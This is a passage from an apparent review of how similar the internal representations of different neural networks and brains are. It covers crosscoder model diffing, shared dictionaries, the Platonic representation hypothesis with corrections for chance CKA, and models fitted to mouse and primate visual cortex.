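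The team replaced the first C with another symbol, which made the answer wrong. They then restored the original activity at one position between the first and second layers. In the transformer and Based, restoring it at the 3 corrected the answer, so the first layer must have stored the C there. In the largest Mamba, restoring it at the 3 had almost no effect, but restoring it at the final C completely corrected the answer, so Mamba had both stored and retrieved the pair within its first layer.

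The convolution again did the pairing, since Mamba failed when its convolution covered only the current token and succeeded when it covered two tokens. Only one of the trained Mambas moved information about the C to the 3 itself, which fits the offset Wang and colleagues found.

Mamba's architecture does not seem to force it to use this method. In another experiment by Arora and colleagues, a Mamba without convolutions learned the transformer's two-layer method on a harder task, where partners need not be neighbours. Mamba's convolution therefore seems to offer a shortcut that training finds first.

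### Searching for what only one model has

Matching dictionary entries after training can find shared features but is poor at finding exclusive ones, since a missing match may just reflect noise. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several models at once, should do better, but joint training favors shared entries. Only a limited number of entries can be active at a time, and a shared entry takes up one place while reducing reconstruction error in both models. If a shared entry removes one unit of error from each model, an exclusive entry must remove more than two from its own model to reduce the total error more.

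Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found this bias when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama had, on average, only 89% of their combined decoder length on the Llama side, so none was clearly exclusive to Llama.

Their remedy is to divide the dictionary in advance into entries for Llama, entries for Qwen and shared entries. An entry reserved for Llama has no direction in Qwen, so Qwen's errors can't pull it towards a shared meaning. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this version recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did. As expected, it also produced more false alarms, because reserved entries have to represent something even if the model has few exclusive features.

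Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate method to check exclusivity in the real models. They fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's, used it to translate an entry's direction, and added the direction to each model's activity while it generated text. Another language model then judged whether the effects were similar. Reserved entries received the highest exclusivity score more often than the most lopsided entries of a standard crosscoder.

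One entry found only in Qwen controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's line on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Another, found only in Llama, produced claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found an entry in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

These differences between models are real, but architecture is an unlikely cause. Llama and Qwen are both transformers, but their makers trained them on different data with different aims. The second comparison also found a Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat this as a replication, but that model descends from Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature.

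They also warn that most exclusive entries don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Even when an entry is exclusive to one model, the other may still represent the concept. Llama, for example, surely represents the Communist Party's positions somehow, but it apparently has no matching direction with the same effect.

### Dense models against mixtures of experts

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of architecture. They trained a dense transformer and a mixture-of-experts model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters for each token.

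A standard crosscoder classed many entries as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. The team concluded that the crosscoder overstated the similarity. They therefore designated some entries as shared, required each to have the same direction in both models, and lowered the penalty on their activity. Earlier work had set this penalty at 10–20% of the ordinary one, but about 70% worked best here, probably because the two models had no common ancestor.

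The new crosscoder found 18,940 shared entries, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. Entries exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often than the shared entries, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Training doesn't align the axes of separate models, so the standard crosscoder's classification of entries with perpendicular directions as shared may have been correct. Forcing shared entries to point the same way in both models wrongly assumes that their axes match. More frequent activation is also an odd sign of specialisation, and the study didn't examine what the entries respond to. It also didn't compare two dense models trained from different seeds, which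 might have differed just as much.

### One dictionary for several models

Other researchers start from the shared features and ask how much of each model they can explain. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models: DINOv2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained on images paired with text; and a plain vision transformer, trained on labelled photographs. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activity as a short list of active entries, and uses that list to reconstruct the activity of all three. Training reduces the sum of the three reconstruction errors, which favours entries that help reconstruct several models' activity but allows entries that help with only one.

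The resulting dictionary had entries for colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. Entries shared by more models also tended to matter more for reconstructing the models' activity, although DINOv2 had some features of its own. All three models are transformers, so Thasarathan and colleagues tested differences in training more than in architecture.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, the method scales the four encoders' outputs to equal size so that the model with the largest activity doesn't dominate, then adds them up and activates the entries with the highest totals. Half of the time, it selects entries using only one model's output, so that the dictionary also works when only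 that model is available.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate autoencoder for each model. When the 128 entries for a token were selected independently for each model, about 59 were common to all four models. An entry's activity had a typical correlation of 0.785 across models.

Some of this agreement arises because the training rewards it. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and fitted a new encoder and decoder to Qwen3.5-2B. In three of every four blocks, this model replaces ordinary attention with linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory. The frozen dictionary explained 97% as much of Qwen3.5-2B's activity as an autoencoder made for that model alone. This is good evidence that most features survived the change of design, although shared data and methods may also explain some of the similarity between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.

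The models seem to represent many of the same things but use them in partly different ways. If a written description clearly fitted an entry in one model, it usually did in the others, with a correlation of about 0.9. But scores for how well the description predicted the entry's effect on the model's output had a correlation of only 0.37–0.46.

### Separating the task, the language and the model

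Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tried to separate several of these influences by testing 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs in two transformers that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B.

For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that contained it and 50 that used its keyword in another role, for example in a comment. A unit counted as active if its response exceeded 0.5 in size. Wilam kept the units that were active for every version of the construct, then removed those that were also active for the bare keyword. The concept fraction is the share of units that remained, and it measures how much of the response belongs to the construct rather than to the keyword.

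The same constructs tended to have high concept fractions in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Fractions were two to three times as high for Rust as for Python in both models, perhaps because Rust's stricter syntax makes its constructs more distinctive.

Concept fractions peaked at different depths in the two models, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, regardless of the input language. For simple constructs such as "import", the number of active units rose sharply in Qwen's second and third layers but gradually in DeepSeek, starting at about the tenth. Wilam concludes that the task determines what receives dedicated units, and the model determines where those units are and how their number grows.

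The agreement on constructs is convincing, but the differences in depth could partly come from the fixed threshold. If activity is generally larger in some layers of one model, more units there will exceed 0.5 whatever they represent. Linear probes distinguished constructs from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer of Qwen, so the information is also present outside the layers where the fraction peaks. Silencing the selected units had the expected specific effect for four of the seven constructs reported in detail, and Wilam ran that test only for Python in Qwen.

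If the difference in depth is real, architecture is not its main cause. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths in Pythia and Mamba, which have very different designs but were trained on the same text. Qwen's peak is about two-thirds of the way through the network and DeepSeek's is about one-fifth, even though the two models have similar designs. They were trained on different text. Training two designs on each of two collections of code, with several seeds for each combination, would show whether the data or the training procedure sets the depth.

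## Scale: whether larger models grow more alike

A much-discussed hypothesis predicts that large networks differ less from one another than small ones do. One might expect the opposite if chance largely decides which features a network learns, because a larger network leaves more room for chance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks approach one shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and more capable. They proposed this even for networks with different objectives and training data, such as those trained only on images and those trained only on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as networks see only pictures or sentences.

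Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will serve them all. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that must also name animals and judge distances has fewer options. If one representation is best for all the tasks together, two small networks may be unable to express it and can fall short in different ways, while two large ones can both come close. But a large network could also fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, so Huh and colleagues add that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that larger ones favour them more strongly.

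They also work out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. At its best, the dot product of its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If beaches appear in 1% of scenes, surfboards in 0.1% and both in 0.05%, the ratio is 50 and K is about 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, a network that sees the pictures and a network that reads the descriptions meet the same probabilities, so both learn 3.9. Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No caption conveys everything about a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech.

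There is also a gap in the premise about tasks. A task constrains a network's outputs, but many representations can lead to the same outputs. If the last step multiplies a representation h by weights W, then for any invertible matrix V

(WV⁻¹)(Vh) = Wh

A network could therefore stretch h in any direction and compensate in W, and no amount of data would rule this out. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in linear autoencoders in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Pairs of networks trained from different starting weights never met their criteria for agreement on CKA or nearest neighbours, however many training examples were used. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, pairs agreed reliably once there were about 4,000 examples.

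*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses another simplified network, which can reach perfect alignment even though most of its lowest-loss solutions aren't aligned. In such cases, something about the training besides low error has to select the shared solution, so the argument depends heavily on the preference for simplicity. Practical networks may reach less arbitrary solutions than the linear ones, though. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on nearest neighbours even without weight decay, a result they hadn't predicted.

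### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models by how many nearest neighbours they shared on a set of photographs. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more.

The comparison between image models and language models used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The image model received the picture and the language model received the caption, and the score was again the share of nearest neighbours they had in common. Scores were higher for language models that predicted text better and for better image models. More detailed captions also raised the score. CLIP agreed especially well with language models, which is unsurprising because it learned from images paired with text.

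The highest score was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They also note that developers often aim for humanlike systems and build them for the same hardware, which could make models alike for reasons that have little to do with reality.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

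Gröger and colleagues found that part of this trend comes from how the scores are calculated. CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. Even if the networks are unrelated, a covariance computed from a limited number of inputs is rarely zero, and squaring prevents the errors from cancelling. If the networks have d_x and d_y units, all independent with variance 1, the expected total over n inputs is d_x d_y/(n − 1), which grows with the number of units. CKA then divides by each network's similarity to itself, which removes only some of this growth.

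Shi and colleagues give the average score over all possible shuffles of the inputs:

chance CKA = √(D_x D_y) / (n − 1), with D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along a network's principal components. D is an effective number of dimensions. Four components with equal variance give D = 4, but variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7.

For a table of random numbers with n inputs and d units, D is about nd/(n + d). Suppose we record 1,024 inputs and compare a made-up image model of 1,024 random units with three made-up language models, also random. With 256 units in the language model, chance CKA is 0.32. With 1,024 it is 0.50, and with 4,096 it is 0.63. A plot of these scores would look like steady progress towards a shared representation, although none of the models represents anything. The chance score for ten nearest neighbours stays at about 0.01 whatever the width. (Trained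 networks usually concentrate their activity in fewer effective dimensions than random ones, so their chance scores are lower than these.)

Depth adds to the problem when researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers. Suppose that unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the scores are independent. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and the best will typically score about 0.126. If one model has 48 layers instead, there are 576 pairs and the best will typically score about 0.131. The increase is small because the gap between the best score and the average grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The larger risk is that a deep model is more likely to include a layer with an unusually high chance-level score.

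Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of image and language models on the Wikipedia pictures, using the shuffled correction described earlier, which repeats the search for the best layer pair after each shuffle. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

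A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no similarity between models after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations.

### Can the correction hide a real trend?

The correlation drops from 0.86 to 0.45 but doesn't disappear. The correction itself can lower it, because the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layer with the highest chance score, which may not be the layer where the models really agree.

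Suppose the best layer scores 0.30 in a small language model and 0.35 in a large one, and shuffled scores at these layers reach 0.05. Rescaling each score against the shuffled scores at its own layer gives 0.26 and 0.32, so agreement rises with size. But if shuffled scores at other layers reach 0.10 in the small model and 0.20 in the large one, the correction uses those thresholds instead. The calibrated scores are then 0.22 and 0.19, and agreement seems to fall.

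Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with image models.

| Family | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance score. When the researchers compared models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept the same direction in each of the four families. They conclude that it is still an open question whether global similarity grows with size, and this seems right.

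Other choices in the analysis also affect the trends. The original study clipped the most extreme activity values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for BLOOMZ and compared layers halfway through the models, the trends for both CKA and nearest neighbours reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. Relying only on nearest neighbours therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The model families are also small, with only three sizes each for OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1, too few for a correlation with size to be statistically significant.

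### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, makes a different objection, that comparing nearest-neighbour scores with CKA changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour scores use short distances and ignore their exact values, whereas CKA uses all distances and depends on their values.

The September study adds a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the proportion of links that the two models' trees share. After the same shuffled correction, this score generally rose with model size, much as the nearest-neighbour score did. Across 204 model pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

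The researchers then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models:

w = exp(−|log(d_X/d_Y)| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances. A 10% difference leaves a weight of 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and almost nothing with τ = 0.01. The nearest-neighbour scores fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of their original values, and the tree scores fell slightly further at each setting. The stricter the test, the weaker the trend with size.

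The September study and Gröger and colleagues thus agree that models share neighbours more than they share distances. They disagree about whether the likeness extends beyond neighbourhoods. The trees are weaker evidence that it does than they seem, because a shortest tree must include the link between each point and its nearest neighbour. If it left one out, adding that link would close a loop containing a longer link from the same point, and removing the longer link would give a shorter tree. In 136 model pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size.

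Different objectives can stretch the same distances differently, but this doesn't explain why real image and language models share neighbours but not distances. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, one learner's squared distance D becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in another, where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 1 become 0.79 and 1.26, which preserves their order but not their ratio. In real models, allowing any curve that preserves order accounted for only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a straight-line fit, so the models also differ in which distances are longer.

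### Ten neighbours among millions

Whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours depends on how many other inputs there are. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a sports car might include any vehicle. Among 15 million, the nearest neighbours in an image model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model are captions about the same make.

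Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement between an image model and a language model on each input's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the inputs. With a million inputs, better language models no longer agreed more with the image model on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. So image and language models increasingly share a coarse arrangement of the world into kinds of things. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that model capacity alone probably can't explain agreement, because a representation also depends on the inputs used to examine it.

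Models trained on the same medium share much finer detail than models trained on different media. Shi and colleagues increased the number of images 64-fold while keeping the number of neighbours at ten, and agreement between image and language models fell by about 91%. Judging by the typical rate of decline, agreement fell by around 60% between pairs of image models and by about 4% between copies of Pythia-410M with different seeds.

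Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 trend has continued in newer language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with DINOv2, an image model, levelled off. When they used Huh and colleagues' measures of text prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued. The levelling-off is evidence against agreement rising without limit, but the image models in this test stayed the same, and they may limit how much agreement is possible.

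Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the distances between sentences in different language models. The rank correlation between models was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among each sentence's nearest 0.5%. Some of this gap may be statistical, because nearby sentences span a narrow range of distances, which tends to lower a correlation. Gröger and colleagues found better evidence for local agreement, but they measured how agreement changes with capability, while Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree at each distance scale. Both results can hold, because agreement can be highest for the coarse arrangement and still grow with capability only among neighbours.

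### Features and circuits in small and large models

Population scores don't show which features a larger model keeps and which it adds. The evidence on that is much thinner.

Some features persist across models of very different sizes. The periodic codes for numbers described earlier appear in both GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which has hundreds of times as many parameters. Circuits can persist too, at least within a model family. The Qwen models use much the same circuit to compare two numbers at every size studied.

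Other features and circuits appear only in larger models. The transformer's usual induction circuit needs at least two layers because its two attention heads work one after the other. The small models in the number study couldn't represent remainders after division by 3 or 7, but some larger pretrained ones could. Those larger models were also trained on far more text, so size may not be the cause. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to track categories of knowledge across model sizes, and describes concepts going from sparse or absent to richly represented as models grow.

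Larger models don't look more alike by every measure. A smaller share of units recurred across seeds in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns how models represent distances between inputs, not single units. But it does mean that more units needn't match when population similarity rises.

### Splitting in the model and splitting in the dictionary

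Suppose a small model's dictionary has one entry for dogs, while a large model's has separate entries for terriers and hounds. The feature may have split because the larger model draws a distinction that the smaller one doesn't. But researchers often give a larger model a larger dictionary, and a larger dictionary can produce the split by itself.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses how an autoencoder divides its dictionary entries among features. If every feature is either present or absent, each needs one entry, and a dictionary of N entries learns the N most common features. A larger dictionary therefore finds rarer features even though the model being studied hasn't changed.

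A feature can also vary continuously. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that larger dictionaries divided it into shorter arcs, with an entry for each. With 24 evenly spaced entries, neighbouring directions would be 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. Someone reading the dictionary might report 24 features, although the data contain only one circle.

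This tiling can use up entries that would otherwise represent rarer features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the error on each continuous feature falls as n^−β when it has n entries. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, where just the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

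Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this tiling happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping, and the autoencoders didn't tile the shape. If features in real models vary in strength in the same way, tiling may be rare.

A linear probe trained on the small model's raw activity to tell terriers from hounds could help separate the two kinds of splitting. If the probe succeeded, the distinction was already there and the small dictionary had failed to capture it. If probing failed on the small model but succeeded on the large one, that would be good evidence that the model's own representation had changed. Training dictionaries of several sizes on each model would also help, since a split that appears at every size in the large model and at none in the small one is unlikely to come from the dictionary.

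### Features keep changing during training

A model's features also depend on how long it has trained. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on successive checkpoints of three language models, each with about a billion parameters, so each model's size stayed the same across its checkpoints.

Pythia-1B learned to match verbs to their subjects early in training. Its accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion. But the features it used kept changing. Early features often responded to particular fragments, such as "ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to whole grammatical classes, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. One feature, for compound nouns in scientific writing, had almost all its effect at 4 billion tokens and almost none at 128 million or 286 billion.

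Features can also merge. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at first had a separate feature for the main verb in English. With more training, it came to rely on features that worked in several languages, such as one for relative pronouns. Between 55 and 341 billion training tokens, the most important features for verb agreement overlapped more across languages, especially languages written in Latin script, although accuracy hardly changed. The model kept more language-specific features for Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement. Bayazit and colleagues interpreted the features by hand and estimated their effects from gradients, so the labels for individual features are less certain than the overall shift.

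If a large model has an abstract feature that a small one lacks, the small model may simply be at an earlier stage of learning. Training both on the same amount of text doesn't fully rule this out, since larger models usually learn more from the same text. It would be safer to compare each model at several stages of training, including stages at which they predict text equally well.

### Larger brains

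The cat's V1 has about 90 times as many neurons as the mouse's, and both contain edge-tuned cells, but only the cat's has pinwheels. In Weigand and Cuntz's model, adding neurons can turn a layout without pinwheels into one with them, without changing any cell's preferred angle. So size could abruptly change how cells are arranged without changing their tuning. However, the agouti and the wallaby don't fit this pattern, and real mouse and cat cells differ somewhat in tuning.

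This partly resembles what happens in artificial networks, where common features also survive a large change in size and a new arrangement can become possible once there are enough parts. The induction circuit, for example, becomes possible with a second layer. But the new arrangement in cortex is a spatial one, and most artificial units have no spatial position. Developers can also train models of different sizes on the same text, whereas a cat differs from a mouse in its eyes, ancestry and way of life as well as in the size of its cortex.

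Larger brains don't seem to approach one layout, since the agouti and the cat have V1s of nearly equal area but arrange the cells differently. The two layouts could still have the same population geometry, so this isn't evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. To test the hypothesis in brains, researchers would have to show the same images to related animals with large and small cortices and compare the distances between the responses.

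The effect of cell number on layout might be easier to isolate in artificial networks whose units have positions. Researchers could gradually widen such a network while keeping the images, the objective and the spatial term the same. If pinwheels replaced a salt-and-pepper layout at some width while the units' tuning stayed the same, the number of units would be enough to explain the change, without any difference in ancestry or eyes.

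## Objective, training data and niche: artificial networks compared with brains

Researchers can change an artificial network's objective or add processing stages, which they can't do in a monkey or mouse, and see which version best predicts recordings from a real animal. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), an early comparison, found that the best image networks of the time supported object recognition as well as monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area. In both, pictures of the same kind of object produced similar activity even when its position, pose, size or background changed. However, two systems can perform equally well with different features, so later studies compare the responses themselves.

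### Building a network for a mouse

Networks that predicted primate cortex well did poorly at predicting mouse cortex. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the networks' design and training were unsuited to mice. The networks had many layers and learned to sort detailed photographs into a thousand categories chosen by people, whereas a mouse has fewer stages of visual processing, sees poorly and is not taught to name objects.

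The team used recordings from six visual areas of mice shown 118 photographs 50 times each. They used half of the photographs to fit a regression that predicts the mouse neurons' responses from a network's units, then tested it on the other half. The score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise.

The team based the image resolution on the finest stripes a mouse can see, about 0.5 cycles per degree. One cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so one pixel per degree is enough. Mouse V1 covers 60 to 90 degrees of the visual field, so they shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels.

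They also replaced category labels with contrastive objectives, which need no labels. The network receives two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two different crops, and learns to represent them more similarly to each other than to other photographs. A typical version minimises

L = −log [e^(s/T) / (e^(s/T) + Σ_j e^(s_j/T))]

where s is the similarity between the two versions, each s_j is the similarity to another photograph, and T is a constant. With T = 0.5, two other photographs and all similarities equal, L is 1.10. If s rises to 0.9 while the other two similarities are 0.1, L falls to 0.34. A network trained on labels can discard the differences between two photographs of the same breed of dog, but a contrastive network has to keep some of them.

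| Network | Objective | Picture width (pixels) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (16 layers) | Category labels | 224 | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | Category labels | 64 | 33.2% |
| VGG16 | Contrastive | 64 | 37.8% |
| AlexNet (8 layers) | Category labels | 64 | 37.3% |
| AlexNet | Contrastive | 64 | 41.3% |
| ResNet-101 (101 layers) | Contrastive | 64 | 39.9% |
| Small network (4 layers) | Reconstruct the picture sparsely | 64 | 36.0% |
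| Small network | None (random weights) | 64 | 32.8% |

The best network predicted a mouse's neurons about 90% as well as other mice's neurons did. Lower resolution added 7 points for VGG16, and the contrastive objective added 4 or 5 points for either network. The evidence on depth is weaker. AlexNet did slightly better than the much deeper ResNet-101 here, but the two tied on an older set of recordings. Predicting mouse cortex evidently doesn't require a deep network, though depth may not reduce accuracy much.

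The small untrained network in the last row scored about four-fifths as high as the best network, and higher than the original VGG16. Much of what a regression can predict in these recordings therefore doesn't depend on learned features.

### Did a mouse's way of life predict the best network?

Resolution made the largest difference, and it is a property of the eye, which also figures in the retinal explanations of pinwheels. The benefit of the contrastive objective is harder to connect with a mouse's way of life. Nayebi and colleagues tried to do so by giving a simulated rodent the first four layers of AlexNet as its visual system and training the rest of its controller to collect rewards in a maze. The rodent earned an average reward of 297 with layers trained contrastively on ImageNet photographs and 262 with layers trained on labels. They conclude that mouse cortex is a light, general-purpose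 system that can support many tasks.

Contrary to a more direct ecological prediction, layers trained on views from inside the maze fitted mouse neurons worse than layers trained on ImageNet, whichever kind of objective Nayebi and colleagues used. They suggest that the simulated images weren't realistic enough, which is plausible because ImageNet's photographs show the natural world. Still, the study provides much better evidence that mouse-like resolution improves the fit than that mouse-like experience does. Copying the mouse's anatomy didn't help either. MouseNet, a network based on the known connections between mouse visual areas, scored 36.0% with a contrastive objective.

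The correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its fit to neurons also differed between mice and primates. Nayebi and colleagues found that it was −0.16 in mice, compared with 0.92 in earlier primate data. In primates, contrastive networks and networks trained on labels had predicted neurons about equally well. These results fit the idea that categorising objects matters more to primate vision than to mouse vision. However, the two correlations come from different sets of models and images, and the 118 photographs in the mouse data are few for telling good models apart.

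### The dimensions that many networks share

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for the one objective or architecture that makes a network brain-like. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, looked instead for what different networks have in common. They compared 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, 19 with different architectures and 9 with different training tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. For each principal component d of a network's activity, they computed

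universality(d) = median over other networks m of corr(d, d̂_m)

brain similarity(d) = mean over people n of corr(d, d̂_n)

Here d̂_m is the best prediction of the component by regression from network m, and d̂_n is the best prediction from the brain scans of person n. Eight people viewed the same 872 photographs.

Most of the more than 200,000 components could not be predicted from other networks or from brains. A small minority were highly predictable from both, and hardly any were predictable from brains but not from other networks. The pattern looked much the same whether the networks differed in seed, architecture or task.

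Networks with random weights also shared components, because natural images have regularities that survive random filtering. But those components matched brains much less closely, so training evidently matters. In the trained networks, shared components also appeared in late layers, where they grouped pictures of animals, food, sports and people. This grouping correlated at 0.35 with a grouping based on written captions, compared with 0.00 for the least shared components.

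Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten, or even five, most widely shared components of each network and compared the distances between pictures in the networks with those in the brains. The match hardly changed, and it improved slightly for trained networks. Shared dimensions therefore account for most of the similarity that this common test detects. The mouse study is consistent with this, because changing the objective there shifted the score by only a few points.

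Brains and networks may share more than these results suggest, and architecture may matter more. Each measurement in the brain scans averaged over a block of tissue 1.8 mm across, containing a great many neurons. This averaging preserves broad distinctions, such as animal versus food, better than fine ones. The researchers also kept only each feature's strongest response anywhere in the picture, which removed information about position.

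Chen and Bonner tested whether brain activity could predict the components of networks, so a feature that exists only in brains would never enter their comparison or lower any score. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, also caution that measures of population geometry ignore the tuning of individual neurons, which may not be arbitrary. A debate at CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, addressed whether features that networks don't share must also be unlike the brain's. Chen and Bonner found few exceptions, which suggests that such features usually are unlike the brain's, at least at the resolution of a brain scan.

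### Changing the pictures

Nearly all the networks in that comparison learned from the same collection of photographs or a subset of it, so shared pictures could explain the shared dimensions. In a small test, Chen and Bonner compared four networks with the same architecture and objective but trained on different pictures, including objects, complex scenes, faces and places. They still found shared dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like. In *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, Guth and Ménard similarly found that networks trained to classify different image datasets had similar weight statistics.

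The training images seem to matter more for particular associations. Networks can learn, as people do, that certain objects belong in certain scenes, but Bracci (2023) found that this depended on how often the objects and scenes appeared together in the training images. A network could therefore share broad dimensions with people but associate different objects with kitchens.

*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, by Hosseini and colleagues, varied the test stimuli rather than the models. The researchers selected some sentences and images that different models represented similarly, and others that they represented differently. In both language and vision, models matched brains better on the stimuli they represented similarly.

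This usefully adds to Chen and Bonner's result because agreement between models predicted, for new recordings, when the models would also agree with brains. But stimuli that differ more obviously from one another could raise agreement both between models and with brains. A strict test would match the two sets of stimuli on how obviously the stimuli within each set differ and how reliably they activate the brain.

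### Do better models match brains better?

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received written captions. They measured each model's match with the brain using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The correlation between this match and performance on standard tests was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

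These correlations measure how closely brain match tracks performance across models, not how strong the match is, so the figure for language models doesn't mean they are 89% brain-like. If three models scored 50, 60 and 70 on a test and had CKA scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the correlation would be 1 even though every match was weak. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit on performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain match among these language models and about 28% among the vision models.

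These results also reveal little about how brains process language, because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures, not reading. A language model could score well by inferring from the caption what the scene contained. The 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges this, describing the result as a match in visual meaning and warning against comparing the two correlations directly.

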